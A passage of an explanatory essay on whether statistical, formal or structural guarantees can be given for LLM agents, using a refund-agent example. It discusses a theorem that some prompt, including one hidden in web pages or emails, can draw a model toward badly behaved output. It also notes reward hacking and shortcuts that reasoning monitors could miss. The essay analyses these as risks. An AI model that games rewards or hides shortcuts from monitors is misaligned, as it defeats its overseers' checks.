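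But a stalled 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, is also compatible with the rapid gains that OpenAI reports on longer tasks. Opus 4.5 set METR's record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon barely differed from that of older models. Progress at 50% helps a researcher who can hand out ten long tasks and keep the five that work, but a shop that wants to issue refunds without anyone checking them needs progress at 80%.

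## Can any guarantee be given for an agent built on a pretrained model?

A shop will want more than a good record before it lets its agent issue refunds that nobody checks. The simplest option is to run many tests and count the failures.

### Counting clean runs

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives, when n is large,

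$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n tests without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The table shows how much testing this takes for a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day and checks every one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
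| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 8,200 years |

If the agent fails once during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the test needs about 47,000 runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The last row is the aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite for catastrophic errors, which is measured in flight hours rather than requests. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log 3 billion hours, so aircraft engineers rely on calculation as well as testing. If one system fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup once in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure those two rates and give physical reasons why the failures are independent, but nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates.

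The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble the requests the agent will get. Running 300 scripted requests 100 times each gives 30,000 runs but only 300 different requests. If 1% of customers pay by gift card, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 300 requests involves one, in which case repeating the tests will never reveal a problem with gift cards. The rule also assumes that the grading catches every failure. If it misses half of them, 30,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 1 in 5,000. And if the supplier updates the model every month, the shop has to restart its count each month, at about the time it reaches 30,000 runs.

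### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses any model, however bad, to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the refund agent can refund, replace, refuse or ask for evidence, and gives each option a probability.

1. The shop collects 999 past requests for which its workers have established the right decision.
2. It gives each right decision a score, which is 1 minus the probability the agent gave it. A high score means the agent thought the right decision unlikely.
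3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold. Say this is 0.88.
4. For a new request, it keeps every option that scores 0.88 or less, which means every option the agent considers at least 12% likely.

With n past requests and a permitted miss rate of α, the guarantee, as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states it, is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right decision}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

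Here that is between 95% and 95.1%. A poor model gets the same guarantee, but its sets will often be useless because they contain all four options.

The shop might let the agent act whenever the set contains one option and send everything else to a worker. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) similarly uses conformal calibration to decide whether a model should answer or abstain. But the 95% guarantee doesn't apply to the requests the agent handles alone. If half of 1,000 requests produce a single option, and all 50 misses fall in that half, the agent is right only 90% of the time when it acts.

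The guarantee is also an average over requests, so the sets can contain the right decision more than 95% of the time for easy requests and much less often for hard ones. If 5% of customers pay by gift card, the sets could miss the right decision for all of them and still meet the guarantee. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each input is impossible without strong assumptions.

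A version for written answers splits a response into separate factual claims, scores each for its risk of being wrong, and deletes the risky ones. This suits a chatbot better than an agent, because deleting a doubtful claim does little harm, while an agent may take actions that can be hard to undo, such as making a payment.

All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past requests and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Requests from separate customers may satisfy this, but the steps within one case don't, because each depends on the steps before it, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Treating each whole case as one example avoids the problem but gives no warning partway through a case. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the method to agents, but its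 guarantee of the chosen coverage holds only in the long run and assumes that the agent's behaviour stabilises during training.

A developer also can't get a reliable confidence for a whole task by calibrating the agent's confidence at each step and multiplying. Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If the agent reports 50% confidence at each step, it is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 25% for the whole task. But the true success rate is 50% if the two steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if each succeeds exactly when the other fails. In their experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

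### Bounds from training data

Some guarantees come from the training data and the size of the model, with no separate test. They are called generalisation bounds, and they limit how much worse a model can do on new data from the same source. The basic version, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, is

$$R \le \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

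R̂ is the model's error on m training examples and R its expected error on new ones. Δ is the range of possible errors, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. P is the weight given to each possible model before anyone looks at the data, and it is larger for models that compress into a small file. The term ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the size of that file in bits. There are few small files, so one of them is unlikely to fit the data by chance.

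For years such bounds were vacuous for language models, meaning they guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. The 2023 paper gave the first useful ones, but only for models so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token as an example instead of each document, which made m far larger. This let them extend the bounds to Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The 7-billion-parameter model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model's at most 58.3%.

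The larger model predicts better but has a worse bound because its file is bigger. At two bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 14 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data, the square-root term in the bound is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and about 20 for the larger one.

These bounds apply only to new next tokens drawn for contexts already in the data. The versions of LLaMA 2 trained for conversation got worse bounds than the base models, because that training makes them worse at predicting general text. A shop that chose between them by the bound would therefore pick a base model, which is unsuited to serving customers.

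Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved bounds on how much higher a model's loss can be on new data than on its training data. These bounds tighten as models grow, provided that the data grow in proportion. In their example of a typical case, the log loss is about 2 on the training data and at most 1.8 higher on new data.

We can infer very little about harm from a bound on log loss, however small the gap becomes. Suppose that a refund case takes 2,000 tokens and that one of those tokens determines whether the customer gets the money. A good agent gives the right decision a probability of 99%, and a bad one gives it 50%. The bad agent's log loss on that token is higher by ln(0.99/0.50), or 0.68. Averaged over the case, the difference is only 0.0003 per token, so a guarantee with 1.8 of slack can't be used to distinguish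 the two agents.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoided this problem by bounding the share of tasks that a model completes. They took the pretrained model as given, so only the changes made by later training counted towards the size of the file. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then trained a second copy to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's accuracy, and its changes took up about 15,000 times less space.

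The accuracy guaranteed at 95% confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In the database tasks, the model could query the database for up to five turns before answering, so this is a guarantee for a simple agent. The guarantee covers new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, but not live tools whose behaviour changes. Nobody has shown that the compression works for much larger models.

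It also took at least 438,000 training tasks in each field. If the changes took up 7,000 bits, the square root would be about 7 percentage points with 456,000 tasks, but 49 points with 10,000. A team with only 10,000 marked cases would do better to hold them out as a test. The formula then no longer includes the file size, as Zhu and colleagues show for a separate set of test data, and the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. Generalisation bounds help explain why trained models work on new examples, but a plain test is usually a better way to certify a model.

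### Voters and a million moves

Engineers who can't make a part more reliable often use several. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

If all three fail on the same requests, the majority is still right 90% of the time, and the shop has paid three times as much for no improvement. If the agents share only some of their errors, such as failures on the same 5% of requests, adding more agents can't bring the failure rate below 5%. Lin and colleagues warn that agents with similar training may agree because they make the same mistakes, and nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey run on three families of models.

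*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting can keep a very long task free of errors when the individual models' errors are mostly independent. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). A model working alone with an error rate of one in 1,000 per move would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 10,000 moves.

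MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for each move:

1. The model receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else.
2. It proposes the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move.

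If a single response is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the vote picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle is solved correctly about 99.9% of the time. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues completed the full puzzle without errors using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

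The errors weren't completely independent. Although the model never got the same move wrong both times when the researchers ran it twice on a sample of 10,000 moves, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Such moves are dangerous because the formula requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step, not just on average. If p fell to 40% on some step, voting would cut the chance of getting that step right to 23%.

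The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the prompt contained a correct strategy, a few lines of text describe the position completely, and identical moves are easy to recognise. An ordinary program can also solve it perfectly, but the researchers chose it to test whether a model could carry out a long plan, not whether it could find one. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split up this way. In a refund case, looking up an order and checking a date would be easy to split off, but judging whether a customer's story is believable wouldn't. Voting might not catch a convincing lie, since every vote would be based on the same false story.

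### Checking the output

Some guarantees don't depend on the model. Mathematicians could trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because Lean checked every step. A model that is wrong 99% of the time would do no harm here, because Lean would reject its invalid proofs.

People then have to trust only the checker and the statement it checked. They still have to read the statement, in case it differs from the theorem they had in mind, but it is much shorter than the proof. Programs can be checked in the same way, but the statement is easier to get wrong. For example, if a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The developer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input.

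Much of a refund can be specified this way. Code can confirm that the order exists, belongs to this customer and is less than 30 days old, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the customer pressed a button to confirm. These checks hold whatever the agent writes, even if a fraudster has manipulated it. But they depend on the database being accurate. If a warehouse worker scanned the wrong parcel, the refund can be wrong even though it passes every check.

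Most of what people want from agents is harder to write down. No formula defines a fair reply to an angry customer, and a developer who uses a rough substitute risks the kind of reward hacking that Dharna and colleagues collected. Checks are also better at preventing bad actions than at producing good ones. For example, an agent that never refunds anyone satisfies every rule in the last paragraph.

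### A theorem about prompts

Training might seem to offer another kind of guarantee by making some behaviour so rare that it never matters. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this fails against someone who can choose the prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

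$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component P₋ before the model receives any prompt. If α is above zero, then for any desired closeness, some prompt brings the whole model's average behaviour that close to the bad component's. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

This follows from the same arithmetic as the shift from the careful programmer to a malicious one after three examples of insecure code. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. After six sentences the two components are equally likely, and after nine the bad one has a weight of 99.9%. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only three more sentences. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, makes the necessary prompt longer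 but doesn't rule it out. Generating several replies and choosing the best behaved doesn't rule it out either.

The theorem applies only if the model's bad component keeps behaving badly after every prompt and stays measurably different from the good one however long the text becomes. A language model gives every possible sentence some probability above zero, but that alone doesn't mean a prompt can make it do anything. For example, a model might insert an insult at random once in a billion sentences, whatever came before. No prompt would make it insult people more often, because the insults don't belong to a character that a prompt could bring out. Whether real models contain components like those in the theorem is an empirical question. Much of the evidence on personas suggests that they contain something similar, but Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract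 the components, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins in their experiments. A few sentences were enough to shift the behaviour of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, roughly as the theory predicted.

The theorem also has practical limits. It shows that a prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. It concerns a model with fixed weights that can be influenced only through its prompt, so it doesn't apply to a filter on incoming messages or to code that blocks a payment. But agents read web pages and emails as well as their users' messages, so the attacker needn't be the user.

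The theorem is compatible with the statistical guarantees because they concern different prompts. An agent could pass 30,000 randomly chosen tests and satisfy Foster and colleagues' bound on imitation, yet still fail every time it receives one unusual message. Random testing would almost never find that message, but someone who could profit from the failure might.

### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending output checking from mathematics to actions. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The proof can concern a bound on the probability of harm, and it can cover a proposed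 plan without covering the network that wrote it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on this idea, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

Andrew Dickson gave the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as its description of the world is accurate, and nobody can prove that accuracy. The description can be nearly exact for software or a chip, but no one has a precise enough model of how a new molecule affects the human body, or the measurements such a model would need.

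Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It can allow for a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one, and a monitor can hand over control to a simpler, safer system when something happens outside that range. This is plausible for a power grid, which engineers already model in detail. For a shop, it would be easy to model the orders and payments, but not how customers behave.

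The proofs of 2026 strengthen one part of the plan, the verifier. Writing formal proofs used to take experts years, and AI can now do much of that work in days. The plan still needs a world model and a definition of harm, and Dickson's objection applies to those.

### A predictor that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories, attaching a probability to each answer. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model what people would write, whereas the Scientist AI would treat what people wrote as evidence and estimate whether it is true. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

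Such a system could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before each refund, it would estimate the probability that the payment causes harm, and block the payment if that probability was too high. It would have to estimate what happens if the agent pays, whereas support records show what happened when informed workers paid. In Ortega and colleagues' prize-and-frog game, confusing the two led the model to treat a guess as knowledge.

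One objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent by putting a question-answering system in a loop, asking it which action would best achieve a goal, and carrying out the answer. Companies have good commercial reasons to do so, since customers pay for finished work. Part of Bengio's answer is to accept that agents will exist and use the guardrail to try to make them safer.

The guardrail then has to be right about rare events, for which there is the least data. Even if it is perfectly calibrated and blocks every action with more than a one in 1,000 chance of harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just below that limit will cause about ten harmful results. The guardrail therefore also needs a limit on the total risk across all actions.

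### Safety cases

A company that can't prove a system is safe can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The nuclear and rail industries have used safety cases for decades, and OpenAI adopted them in 2026.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the main arguments that a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the third is hard to make because researchers don't know enough about how dispositions form. Developers therefore have to rely on controls for much of their case, such as monitors that read a model's reasoning. But Google's accidental penalty showed that training can teach a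 model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, which such monitors could miss.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people who prepared it mostly assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. An AI company that writes its own safety case while competitors are releasing models has a stronger motive to conclude that its system is safe. The usual remedy is to give outsiders full access, have them look for flaws in the argument, and let them publish what they find.

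A shop can rely less on its agent by limiting refunds in the payment code. If the code limits each refund to $200 and all refunds to $5,000 a day, the agent can't wrongly pay out more than $5,000 a day, regardless of how it was trained or who writes to it. The tests then only have to show that smaller losses are rare. A company whose agents write the code for its own servers and train its next model will find it much harder to set such a limit, because the agents may be working on the software that would enforce it.
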